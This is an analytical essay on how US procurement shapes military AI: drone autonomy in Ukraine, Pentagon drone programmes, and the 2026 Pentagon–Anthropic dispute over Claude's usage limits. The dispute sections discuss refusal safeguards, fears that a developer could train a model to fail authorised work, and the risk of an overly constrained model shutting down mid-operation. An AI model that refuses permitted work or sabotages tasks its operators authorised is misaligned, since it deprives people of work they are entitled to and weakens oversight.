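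Three evaluators score each proposal independently, and the Air Force's budget determines how far down the ranking the awards go. Firms just above and just below that cutoff are usually about equally good, so if those just above it later do much better, the award is the likely reason. Comparing all winners with all losers would mislead, because better firms win more often and would probably have done well anyway. The main sample had 2,283 firms that applied between 2017 and 2019 and had never won one of these awards before.

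Winning an Open award raised a firm's chance of getting a later military contract outside the small-business programme by 11.4 percentage points, of attracting venture capital by 12 points, and of obtaining a patent by 8.9 points. Conventional awards had no positive effect on any of these, although they were worth roughly $150,000 each, compared with roughly $50,000 for an Open award. They did seem to make firms more likely to win another small-business award, which the Air Force was trying to avoid. The margins of error are wide, and Howell and colleagues advise caution about the exact size of the effect on contracts.

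Open competitions also attracted younger firms, often from places such as Silicon Valley, and that might have explained the difference. To check, the researchers looked at 507 firms that had applied to a Conventional competition and later to an Open one. Among these, an Open award still raised the chance of a military contract by about 15 percentage points, but its effect on venture capital was no longer clear.

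Most of this is adaptation, since the Open competitions encouraged firms to find military uses for things they were already developing for private customers. The effect on contracts was larger among firms outside aerospace and defence. An award of $50,000 does not pay for much engineering, and the researchers think it was valuable partly because winners could use it to show investors that a very large customer was interested. If so, a small military award can bring in much larger private sums for military products.

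Their best-known example is Anduril, which received its first government contract, an Open award, in 2019 and had won at least $756 million in military contracts by 2023. The example is weaker than it looks because its founders had set up the company two years before the award, with venture capital, to make military technology. The award may have helped Anduril grow, but it did not turn the company towards weapons.

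### When private money dominates

Missile and space programmes had so much influence on chips because the US government, through the Air Force and NASA, was the buyer of most chips for a few years. No government buys a comparable share of general-purpose AI models, and their developers can raise more from investors than the Pentagon requests for its whole drone programme.

The 5 per cent figure does not transfer to AI either. Suppose, using invented figures, that a government funds $2 billion of AI research a year and companies fund $200 billion. A 10 per cent rise in public funding, or $200 million, would then bring in 5 per cent more private funding, or $10 billion. That is $50 for every public dollar, which is hard to believe. The usual reasons why public funding attracts private funding are also weaker here. Large AI developers have little trouble raising money, and they compete for a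 small pool of researchers, so public projects are more likely to crowd out private ones. A drone start-up is much more like the firms in the Air Force study, because it is short of capital and its investors want to know whether the military will buy.

There is a strong case that defence now follows the commercial frontier, and that the Pentagon is just one more customer, and a slow one. Companies built today's most capable models with private money for civilian customers, and armed forces then looked for ways to use them, as they did with image recognition in 2017. The traditional contractors are in no position to lead. Howell and colleagues found that between 1976 and 2019 the largest ones merged into a much smaller group, and that the quality of their innovation fell relative to the private sector's while their profits grew. DARPA spent a billion dollars in the 1980s trying to produce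 machine intelligence and did not succeed, and commercial investment later did far more to bring it about.

This seems right for general-purpose models, but it is much less convincing for weapons, because they have no civilian market. A developer can sell a language model to a bank, a hospital and an army, but only armed forces will pay for software that finds a camouflaged tank and guides a warhead onto it while the enemy jams the radio link. If they don't ask for it, few companies will spend years making it reliable. A buyer with a tiny share of all AI spending can therefore decide which weapons engineers work on and how much those weapons do without an operator. No government has that power alone, since a company the Pentagon turns down may find a customer in Ukraine or Israel.

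If Congress refuses most of the money for drones, general-purpose models will probably keep improving at about the same pace, while American work on weapons-specific software will slow down. But a delay makes that work cheaper to resume, because as commercial software improves, military contractors have less to add. In 1985, a change of light or a few shadows on the road could confuse Martin Marietta's vehicle, and its engineers had to write much of the vision software themselves. In 2017, Maven's team could start with software that already recognised trucks.

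## How procurement favours autonomy in drones

Ukraine's interest in self-guiding drones grew out of a shortage of artillery shells. Small attack drones appeared at the front in 2023 as a substitute, according to the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine. Most were first-person-view drones, which a pilot flies into a target while watching video from the drone's camera.

The argument that bulk buying leads to autonomy has four steps: an army buys cheap drones in very large numbers, it runs short of skilled pilots, the enemy jams the pilots' radio links, and software on the drone takes over part of the pilot's job. The evidence is stronger for some steps than for others, and an army can respond to both the pilot shortage and the jamming without autonomy.

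### Cheap drones and scarce pilots

Ukraine buys drones in bulk. Ukrainian companies built about 2 million drones in 2024, including more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, according to CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*. Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026) reports that the defence ministry counted almost 820,000 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video.

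The evidence for a shortage of pilots is less direct. First-person-view drones are hard to fly because they don't steady themselves as consumer drones do, and the signal can lag by two or three seconds. Ukraine also has far fewer soldiers than Russia. Janes reports that its defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, acknowledged continuing recruitment problems in June 2026, even though infantry pay had risen to about $7,000 a month. Russia expects to need a million drone specialists by 2030, according to CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, though that figure probably includes many civilian jobs.

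None of this shows how many drones have sat in storage for lack of a pilot, but Ukraine is short of soldiers, so it is reasonable to infer that it is short of pilots too. Armies can also train more pilots, as Russia's private drone schools do, but self-guiding functions make training much quicker. Ukrainian instructors and manufacturers told CSIS that soldiers could learn to use these functions in 30 minutes to a day.

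### Jamming and its two remedies

Russian units protect valuable equipment from drones with portable jammers that reach 200 to 300 metres, and use larger ones to disrupt signals over wide areas. Ukrainian jamming also interferes with Ukrainian drones. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as a drone descends. Front-line operators told CSIS that missions with small, cheap drones typically succeed only 10 to 15 per cent of the time, and that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 per cent of the time.

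A rough check against official totals suggests that the operators were not exaggerating how often they miss. Ukraine planned to buy about 4.5 million small attack drones in 2025, so 820,000 strikes works out at about 18 for every 100 drones. The true rate for single-use drones could be lower, because the strike total includes bomber drones that return and strike again. It could also be higher, because some of the 4.5 million may have arrived late or never flown.

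Terminal guidance is well suited to dealing with jamming. The pilot picks out a vehicle while the drone is still outside the jammer's range, and the software flies only the last few seconds, without needing the radio.

Another remedy is to steer the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which a radio jammer cannot affect. *Winning* (2026), a short item on the military news site StrategyPage, reports that 32 per cent of Ukraine's drones and 24 per cent of Russia's fly this way. These drones cannot fly further than their cable, but the pilot keeps control until impact. Jamming therefore gives an army a strong reason to replace the radio link, and for many short flights a cable is enough.

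### What a hit costs

Suppose a drone costs $500 and hits its target 20 per cent of the time. An army then uses five drones per hit on average, at a cost of $2,500. If adding $300 of guidance to each drone raises the hit rate to 60 per cent, each drone costs $800 but each hit costs about $1,330.

Guidance saves money whenever it raises the hit rate by a larger proportion than it raises the price. Adding $300 of guidance to a $500 drone raises the price by 60 per cent, so the hit rate must rise from 20 per cent to more than 32 per cent. On a $50,000 drone, the same $300 would pay for itself with almost any improvement in the hit rate.

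The prices and hit rates that CSIS collected in Ukraine support autonomy even more strongly. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a guidance module for about $50 to $100. Interviewees from several military organisations and companies agreed that such guidance raises the success rate from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those success rates, adding a $100 module to a $500 drone cuts the cost of a hit from about $3,330 to $800.

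These rates come from interviews rather than controlled trials, and some of the interviewees sell the equipment. A strike can also count as a success if it hits a tank without destroying it. The saving depends heavily on the pilot. For a pilot who already hits half the time, raising the rate to 75 per cent cuts the cost only from $1,000 to $800. Guidance is worth most to an army with many inexperienced pilots, such as one that has expanded its drone force quickly.

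Buying in bulk also makes the software cheaper per drone. Software that cost $30 million to develop (another invented figure) would add $3,000 to each drone in an order of 10,000, but only $30 in an order of a million. Ukrainian companies get a similar benefit by selling guidance as a separate module that fits drones from many manufacturers.

The gains may not last, because the other side adapts. Euromaidan Press reports that Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, said the share of drones reaching their targets was constantly falling. His team was already planning for a front line where pilots have no connection to their drones.

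### How much of the pilot's job moves to the drone

Jamming and a shortage of pilots create demand for different kinds of autonomy. A drone needs only terminal guidance to get past a jammer, and it remains a semi-autonomous weapon. But each drone still needs its own pilot until the software takes over. If an army wants one person to run ten drones at once, the software has to do much of the searching for targets and probably choose some of them.

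Some developers are working towards more autonomous drones. When CSIS spoke to The Fourth Law, the company had a five-stage plan that started with terminal guidance. In a later stage, the pilot would only launch the drone and mark a point on a map, and the drone would fly there, drop its bomb and return. Ukrainian analysts found no parts for operator control in Russia's V2U drones, and CSIS concludes that Russia has likely already used a fully autonomous weapon in combat. It attributes the wider shift away from remote control to jamming, the loss of satellite navigation and heavy losses.

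Most of the drone war so far has depended on pilots. In 2024 Ukraine began buying 10,000 drones with AI features, about 0.5 per cent of the number it built that year. In December 2024 its forces attacked Russian positions near Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and drones and no infantry, but people steered the machines remotely. The long-range Lyutyi drone, which reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flew part of its route autonomously but relied mainly on an operator for the final approach. In mid-2025 the Institute for the Study of War judged that drones with machine learning still needed an operator to identify targets and adapt the software to new conditions.

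Adoption has since sped up. Ukraine began using terminal guidance on a large scale on short-range drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing drones with a range of around 150 miles in 2026, according to Axe's (2026) *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*. Its use on the longer flights is roughly what one would expect from the cost calculation and the limits of cable, although guidance reached the cheapest drones first. Axe describes software that completes an attack after the operator loses contact, which is very different from software that decides what to attack.

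An army can buy millions of drones and still have people steer nearly all of them, as Ukraine did until at least 2024. *Pentagon Pursues 'High-Low' Approach to Drone Procurement* (Klare, 2025) describes a plan to buy vast numbers of cheap, disposable drones alongside fewer, more capable ones. The Pentagon could also have people steer nearly all of the cheap ones.

### Ukraine's marketplace and points

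Ukraine lets its front-line units make many of the buying decisions. They choose drones and components from competing manufacturers on the Brave1 marketplace, where they can also spend points earned for successful strikes. To earn points, a unit submits video of a strike, which officials check and score according to the type of target.

In a personal blog post, *Fighting for Survival*, Vernon doubts that Ukraine would have such a variety of drones without the marketplace. Dozens of manufacturers compete, and their models change constantly. Customers can quickly drop a design that stops working against the latest Russian jammer, without waiting for a headquarters to cancel a contract.

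The points system does not require autonomy, but it gives each unit a direct reason to want anything that raises its hit rate. If a guidance module brings more confirmed hits, the unit can earn enough points to buy more modules. A unit can also earn more points by using a cable, if that raises its hit rate. The system also gives more equipment to units that are already successful, which is efficient if they succeed through skill but less so if they face easier targets. A worse effect may be that it discourages caution, since a unit earns nothing for calling off a strike on a vehicle that might be civilian.

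Russia also lets frontline units test new designs, but the state then chooses which to mass-produce. CSIS gives the example of Molniya, a cheap attack drone that started with civilian engineers and volunteers. The state financed and standardised it after it proved useful in combat. In both countries, a developer with a working guidance program can find a military user before any official has written a requirement for one.

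### Replicator and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group

The Pentagon first tried to choose the drones centrally. In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, announced Replicator, an initiative to field thousands of autonomous systems within two years. The systems were meant to be cheap enough to lose in large numbers and to help offset China's advantage in ships, missiles and troops. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023), an Associated Press article, suggested that the deadline would force officials to decide which AI they trusted in a weapon.

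By August 2025 Replicator had delivered hundreds of systems instead of thousands, according to current and former officials cited by DefenseScoop (2025). The exact number is classified. Officials cited by MeriTalk said that the Pentagon had thousands more on contract. Supporters told The Washington Times (2025) that Replicator's more important achievement was changing how the Pentagon buys new technology.

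*The Pentagon's $54 billion bet on autonomous warfare*, an opinion article in Defense One, gives several reasons for the shortfall. Some of the systems were unfinished or existed only as concepts. Others had persistent technical faults, or cost too much and took too long to build. Replicator also had no dedicated budget line, so officials had to keep taking money from other programmes. According to the article, Replicator also failed to buy software that could command large groups of different drones, although the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026) records that the Pentagon chose seven companies to work on autonomy and control software.

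Replicator is therefore better evidence of slow purchasing than of a failure of autonomy. The military analyst Bill Greenwalt testified to Congress in October 2023 that the Pentagon could not meet such a schedule under its normal purchasing and budget rules, except in very limited circumstances.

In late 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group took over Replicator and put more emphasis on software that could run on many kinds of cheap drone. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice, describes a $100 million contest that the group helped launch in January 2026 for technology that turns a commander's orders into instructions for a swarm. One successful entry planned to use an OpenAI model to translate spoken commands for the machines. With this contest the Pentagon was asking for autonomy directly, whereas Ukraine's guidance modules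 came from units trying to hit more targets.

### A portfolio manager and a new command

On 29 June 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth put most of the Pentagon's drone programmes under one official. His memorandum, the Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), says that the United States "has been slow to field these capabilities at scale". The manager oversees the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group and is responsible for small drones, most uncrewed boats and ground vehicles, swarm software and counter-drone weapons, but does not control the largest existing programmes.

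The manager can direct how the Army, Navy and Air Force spend drone money, change their budget submissions and decide when a drone is ready for mass production. These powers address two of Replicator's problems, scattered authority and uncertain funding, although Congress still has to provide the money. But the manager, who is under pressure to deliver quickly, also sets safety certification standards and can stop a system from being fielded, and these checks could delay delivery.

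The memorandum also gives the manager control of the Pentagon's online drone marketplaces and requires their consolidation. In October the office put Bonnie Evangelista, who had helped found a Pentagon marketplace for commercial AI, in charge of drone buying (Vincent, 2026, *Bonnie Evangelista to lead drone buying on Pentagon's new DRPM-UxS team*). A marketplace alone won't reproduce the Ukrainian system, in which units spend points they have earned in combat and soon find out whether they chose well.

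On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", which would probably include some of the Army's or Navy's powers to buy equipment and train people. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him promising to "fuse procurement with operations at scale", with decisions and money closer to front-line units. He also announced new career paths for troops who specialise in autonomous systems. Each service will set up its own component of the command, according to *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command* (Myers and Tucker, 2026).

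The Autonomous Warfare Command does not yet exist. A planning team called Project Agincourt has until 1 October 2027 to bring it to initial operation. For *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, Vincent (2026) obtained the team's memo of 30 November, which sets a deadline of 7 January for sending the president a nominee for commander. Creating the command requires legislation, but according to the memo, Hegseth can delegate powers he already holds if Congress doesn't act in time.

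If the command opens, it could affect purchases more than any single year's budget request. Replicator depended heavily on Hicks, who left office in January 2025. A permanent command would give a senior commander and thousands of specialists a professional interest in buying more autonomous systems, and they would argue for these purchases in every budget. Their support could sustain weak programmes as well as useful ones between budgets. The Pentagon has created or announced four organisations in a little over three years, and none has yet shown that it can field autonomous drones on anything like Ukraine's scale.

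### Start-ups and their investors

Drone start-ups often develop a product before any government has ordered it, using money from venture capital funds, which buy shares in young companies in the hope of rapid growth. Toh and Ayoub calculate that Anduril's annual defence revenue grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in fiscal 2025, still far below the $76 billion they give for Lockheed Martin, the largest contractor. Yet investors valued Anduril at $60 billion in 2026, about 66 times its defence revenue of the year before. Anduril has other customers, including the US border authorities, but Toh and Ayoub attribute its rising value to the expectation of much larger government sales.

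Drone companies that develop their own software have a reason to prefer autonomy. A company that sells only simple drones has to compete on price. Software is more attractive because a company can sell the same program many times. Anduril uses its Lattice software in border surveillance towers, drones and a headset for soldiers. Shield AI, another American company, supplies its Hivemind software for other makers' aircraft as well as its own. If armies decide that remotely piloted drones are good enough, these companies lose much of their advantage over cheaper rivals.

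The companies argue that the military needs them because the old system is too slow and expensive. Palmer Luckey and other technology entrepreneurs founded Anduril to bring the engineering and cost savings of consumer electronics to defence. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, blames excessive regulation and bureaucracy for the West's failure to deter China. Supporters of looser buying rules also point out that detailed cost paperwork discourages new companies from bidding, and that taxpayers do not bear the loss when a weapon developed with investors' money fails.

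The government accepts much of the complaint about speed. When the U.S. Navy appointed its own manager for robotic systems in August 2026, it blamed slow delivery on "years of fragmented requirements, resourcing, and acquisition practices" (*Department of the Navy Establishes Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager*, 2026).

Autonomous drones have a mixed record in Ukraine. According to Toh and Ayoub, those that American start-ups sent there made frequent errors, were hard to repair and failed against fairly basic jamming. But Shield AI's V-BAT reconnaissance drone kept flying against seven powerful jammers in a Ukrainian test, then found a Russian air-defence battery and relayed its position for a rocket strike. Shield AI told CSIS that Ukraine ordered more than 200 V-BATs when the company could build only 120 a year.

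The companies also try to influence what the Pentagon buys. Anduril spent $1.7 million on lobbying in 2025 and Palantir $4.4 million, far less than Lockheed Martin's $11.7 million but two to three times what each had spent in 2020. They also have more direct access. Michael Obadal, a former Anduril director, became under secretary of the Army in 2025, responsible for the Army's acquisition strategy, though he promised to give up his remaining shares and stay out of most decisions affecting the company. In September 2026 Hegseth named Luckey a director of Project Meridian, which will advise the Pentagon on the technology it needs for future wars.

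## Contract terms for general-purpose AI models

The Pentagon influences Claude, GPT and Gemini through the terms on which it buys them. It didn't pay to create these models, so it can't shape them as it would a drone, by writing a requirement and funding the engineering. But it can press a developer to permit more uses, to supply a version that refuses fewer requests, and to put that version on classified networks where the developer cannot monitor it. If the developer objects, the government can threaten to shut it out of defence work. The Pentagon did this to Anthropic in 2026, and the lawsuits that followed made many details of these arrangements public.

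### How a contract can change a model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes three safeguards on the commercial version of Claude. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, so it declines some requests. Separate software looks for harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. Customers also accept a usage policy that prohibits certain uses of the model.

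Since March 2025 the Pentagon has used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work with looser protections. Its monitoring software gives each prompt a risk score but cannot interrupt anything, and Anthropic cannot see the scores. By January 2026 the usage policy for Pentagon work permitted offensive cyber operations, foreign intelligence analysis and some intelligence collection, but still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon asked the model to do, so it might never have found out about a violation.

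Rewriting the contract does not change how the model behaves. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had to work with the agency and other companies to fix the problem. A clause that permits every lawful use removes only the usage policy's restrictions. If training has made a model decline a task, the military still needs the developer to supply a version that will do it.

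The military also depends on the developer for improvements. A deployed model doesn't change until a new one replaces it, and the Pentagon and cloud companies test each replacement before approving it. The military therefore has firm control over the model it has installed but much less over how the developer trains the next one. This helps explain both sides' fears in the dispute.

### The dispute with Anthropic

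In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million and made similar awards to Google, OpenAI and xAI. That autumn the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform for staff, and told Anthropic to replace its usage restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

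On 9 January 2026, Hegseth extended the demand to every Pentagon contract for AI services, ordering officials in a memorandum on AI strategy to include an "any lawful use" provision. By then, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was exchanging draft contract language by email with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Judge Rita Lin of the California court later described the emails as respectful.

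Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would name it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, its partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private production for national defence, to make Anthropic supply Claude without restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

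Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal paperwork came later, with Michael's four-page risk memo dated 2 March and Hegseth's determination dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

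Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Reports that the company "won" or "lost" usually refer to only one of the cases.

| Date in 2026 | California court | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the measures while the case continues | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to pause the label |
| 27 August | Rules the measures unlawful | |
| 25 September | | Upholds the label, 2–1 |
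| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

In California, Lin held that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an adversary may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Michael had warned in a memo of hidden "backdoors" and of Anthropic disabling Claude during a war. The evidence showed that Anthropic could not access a deployed model, and the government eventually conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. The government's remaining claim was that it could not trust the company. Lin also found that Hegseth had no authority to forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

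It also left in place the label under the second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and on 3 September the Pentagon said that the label stood. The Yale Journal on Regulation points out that the Pentagon used this law instead of winding down the relationship through ordinary procurement channels. When the appeals court refused a pause in April, it weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage military supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

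The same three judges upheld the supply chain risk label in September. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit treated the exclusion as a response to Anthropic's refusal to relax its contractual limits. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that Anthropic might "manipulate Claude's design" so that Claude failed to do work the Pentagon considered authorised (quoted in Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). It rejected the claim of retaliation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

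The two courts partly disagreed because they examined different dangers. Lin was mostly concerned with whether Anthropic could interfere with a model after delivery, and the evidence on that question overwhelmingly favoured the company. The appeals court worried about what Anthropic might train into a model before delivery. That is harder to rule out, because testers can try only a fraction of the situations a model will meet in use, but nobody has produced evidence that Anthropic did or planned this. The worry about unpredictability is also too broad to single out one company. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the models the Pentagon was buying instead.

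Anthropic's request for a rehearing was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case. The full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, although Congress had described the threats it had in mind.

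Both rulings apply for now, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work, but Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider order to contractors remain blocked.

### Who should set the limits

The government's case is mainly about accountability. Voters choose the president, who commands the armed forces through officials whom Congress can question and courts can restrain, but they do not elect the managers of an AI company. The government therefore argues that a supplier should not be able to use its private rules to block a lawful operation that a commander has ordered. Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, said in April that military authority and operational control belong to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon (Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* (2026)).

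There is also a practical worry, because soldiers cannot stop in the middle of an operation to ask a company for permission. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the court took seriously the related danger that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause an operation to fail. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, the only outsider to file a brief on the government's side, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (2026), he objects to a supplier of critical software keeping control over lawful military uses.

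The Pentagon says it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose Anthropic refused, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It still has a reason for its demand. If one supplier may add its own list of forbidden uses, others may too, and an officer planning an operation would have to check several companies' rules as well as the law.

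Anthropic's case rests on its knowledge of its own product. After training and testing Claude, it judged the model too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. In January, Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from an understanding of how these models behave and fail, and that Anthropic was not second-guessing the Pentagon's expertise in running operations. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, and that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. A contract term permitting "any lawful use" offers little protection in those cases.

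Anthropic also claimed a seller's ordinary freedom to refuse a sale. A chemical company, for example, may refuse to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, even if the use is legal and the customer is a government. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions, said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

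The reliability argument is convincing for autonomous weapons, at least until tests show that a model is reliable enough. Such tests might not have ended the dispute, because Anthropic also told the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values". The surveillance argument is partly about reliability, but largely about what the law ought to forbid. The government has a better case that elected officials should decide that question, although its case would be stronger if Congress had decided it.

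Much of this can be reconciled. Even Thayer accepts that the Pentagon can insist on its terms and a developer can turn them down. The remaining disagreement is whether the government may then call the developer a security risk. A refusal becomes something like a veto if the armed forces have already built their systems around a single model. But that dependence is a reason to have a second supplier, and Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had plenty of other suppliers.

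### What other developers accepted

In the same February meeting, Hegseth said that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced its own deal hours after the Pentagon said it would cut ties with Anthropic. The contract wording OpenAI published allows the Pentagon to use the company's models for all lawful purposes. It also bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

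This gives the developer much less say than Anthropic wanted. Anthropic's ban applied regardless of what the rules permitted, whereas OpenAI's clause forbids only what some other rule already forbids. The Pentagon writes one of the most important of those rules, Directive 3000.09, and Trump has since ordered a new version. OpenAI said that its contract referred to the rules as they stood when it signed, which would limit the effect of a rewrite if a court read the contract that way. It also said that technical safeguards would back up the wording. In a leaked internal message, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". His judgement should be discounted somewhat because he runs a direct competitor that had just lost the customer, but he was right that the contract's wording alone would not prevent much.

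Less is public about what Google and xAI accepted. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their products on its classified networks. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* mentions these agreements but does not name the companies or give any terms. If officials followed the January memorandum, each contract contains the "any lawful use" provision. OpenAI's example suggests that a developer could add some wording around the provision if the Pentagon kept the final say.

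A company's employees may disagree with a contract it signs. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the appeals court. In the California case, 38 employees of major AI companies warned that the government's measures would discourage experts from debating the technology's potential for "catastrophic misuse".

### NSPM-11

On 5 June 2026 Trump turned much of the Pentagon's position into policy for all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires them to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system on which their missions depend. Companies also may not materially change such a system without the government's knowledge and approval.

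The new terms change little for a model like Claude Gov, because Anthropic could not access it after delivery anyway. They matter more for a model that a developer runs on its own computers and can update or switch off at any time. The terms protect soldiers from a supplier that changes its mind, but they could also delay an urgent repair. Suppose the developer discovers that its model misreads a certain kind of map. Today it might withdraw the model within the hour. Under the new terms it would first have to convince an agency, which might reasonably prefer a flawed tool to none in the middle of a battle.

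The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies, including subcontractors, that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" at odds with its policies. Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year for purposes such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to the White House within 30 days.

The law firm Crowell & Moring describes this as an order to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The text is narrower, since it requires repeated conduct and does not mention usage limits. But it lets agencies decide what counts as a pattern, and a company negotiating a contract will probably assume they will interpret the term broadly. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the firm expects agencies to turn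 the memorandum's principles into contract requirements.

Agencies could already end most federal contracts for convenience, without saying that the supplier had done anything wrong. The memorandum also mentions termination for default, which treats the supplier as having broken the contract and can leave the supplier with extra costs and a bad record when bidding for other work.

The same memorandum requires AI systems to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor what a system does and correct it when necessary, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards given objectives. Read alongside the ban on interference by suppliers, these are requirements for control by the government. They are consistent with the ban, but a developer that notices its model behaving strangely can no longer act alone,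 so the agency using the model needs staff who can also notice such behaviour.

The memorandum calls for standard testing methods within 120 days and prioritizes research on steerability and controllability, though only if Congress provides money. These measures do not show that anyone can control a model, and developers cannot yet guarantee that a model will pursue only the objectives it is given. The Pentagon's lawyers made a similar point in court when they called AI models black boxes.

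A steerable model, one that follows any objective its operator sets, is easier to command but also less likely to refuse an unlawful order. The memorandum relies on the chain of command to prevent this. It forbids agencies to use AI for unlawful surveillance or to censor free speech, and holds commanders responsible for obeying these bans. The privacy group EPIC, in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), dismisses the memorandum's language on constitutional rights and privacy as "lip service".

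### Money and legal power

Anthropic's agreement was worth up to $200 million, or at most $100 million a year, with no guarantee that the full amount would be spent. The company told the California court that the government's measures could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the most that the agreement could pay in a year, and would mean that the agreement would have supplied no more than 5 per cent of Anthropic's revenue, and probably far less. Anthropic's share sale in November raised about 400 times the agreement's full value.

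Anthropic made the estimate of lost revenue itself, and a high figure helped its case, but the government offered no evidence against the estimate. Most of the threat to revenue came from other customers. More than a hundred businesses told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it. One partner, with a contract worth millions of dollars a year, switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons.

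The Pentagon's leverage over a large developer comes mainly from legal power that frightens the developer's other customers, who can cut back further than the law requires. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor that uses Claude only for payroll might decide that proving this use is separate from its defence work is not worth the trouble. The trade association CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, complains in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of where they stand.

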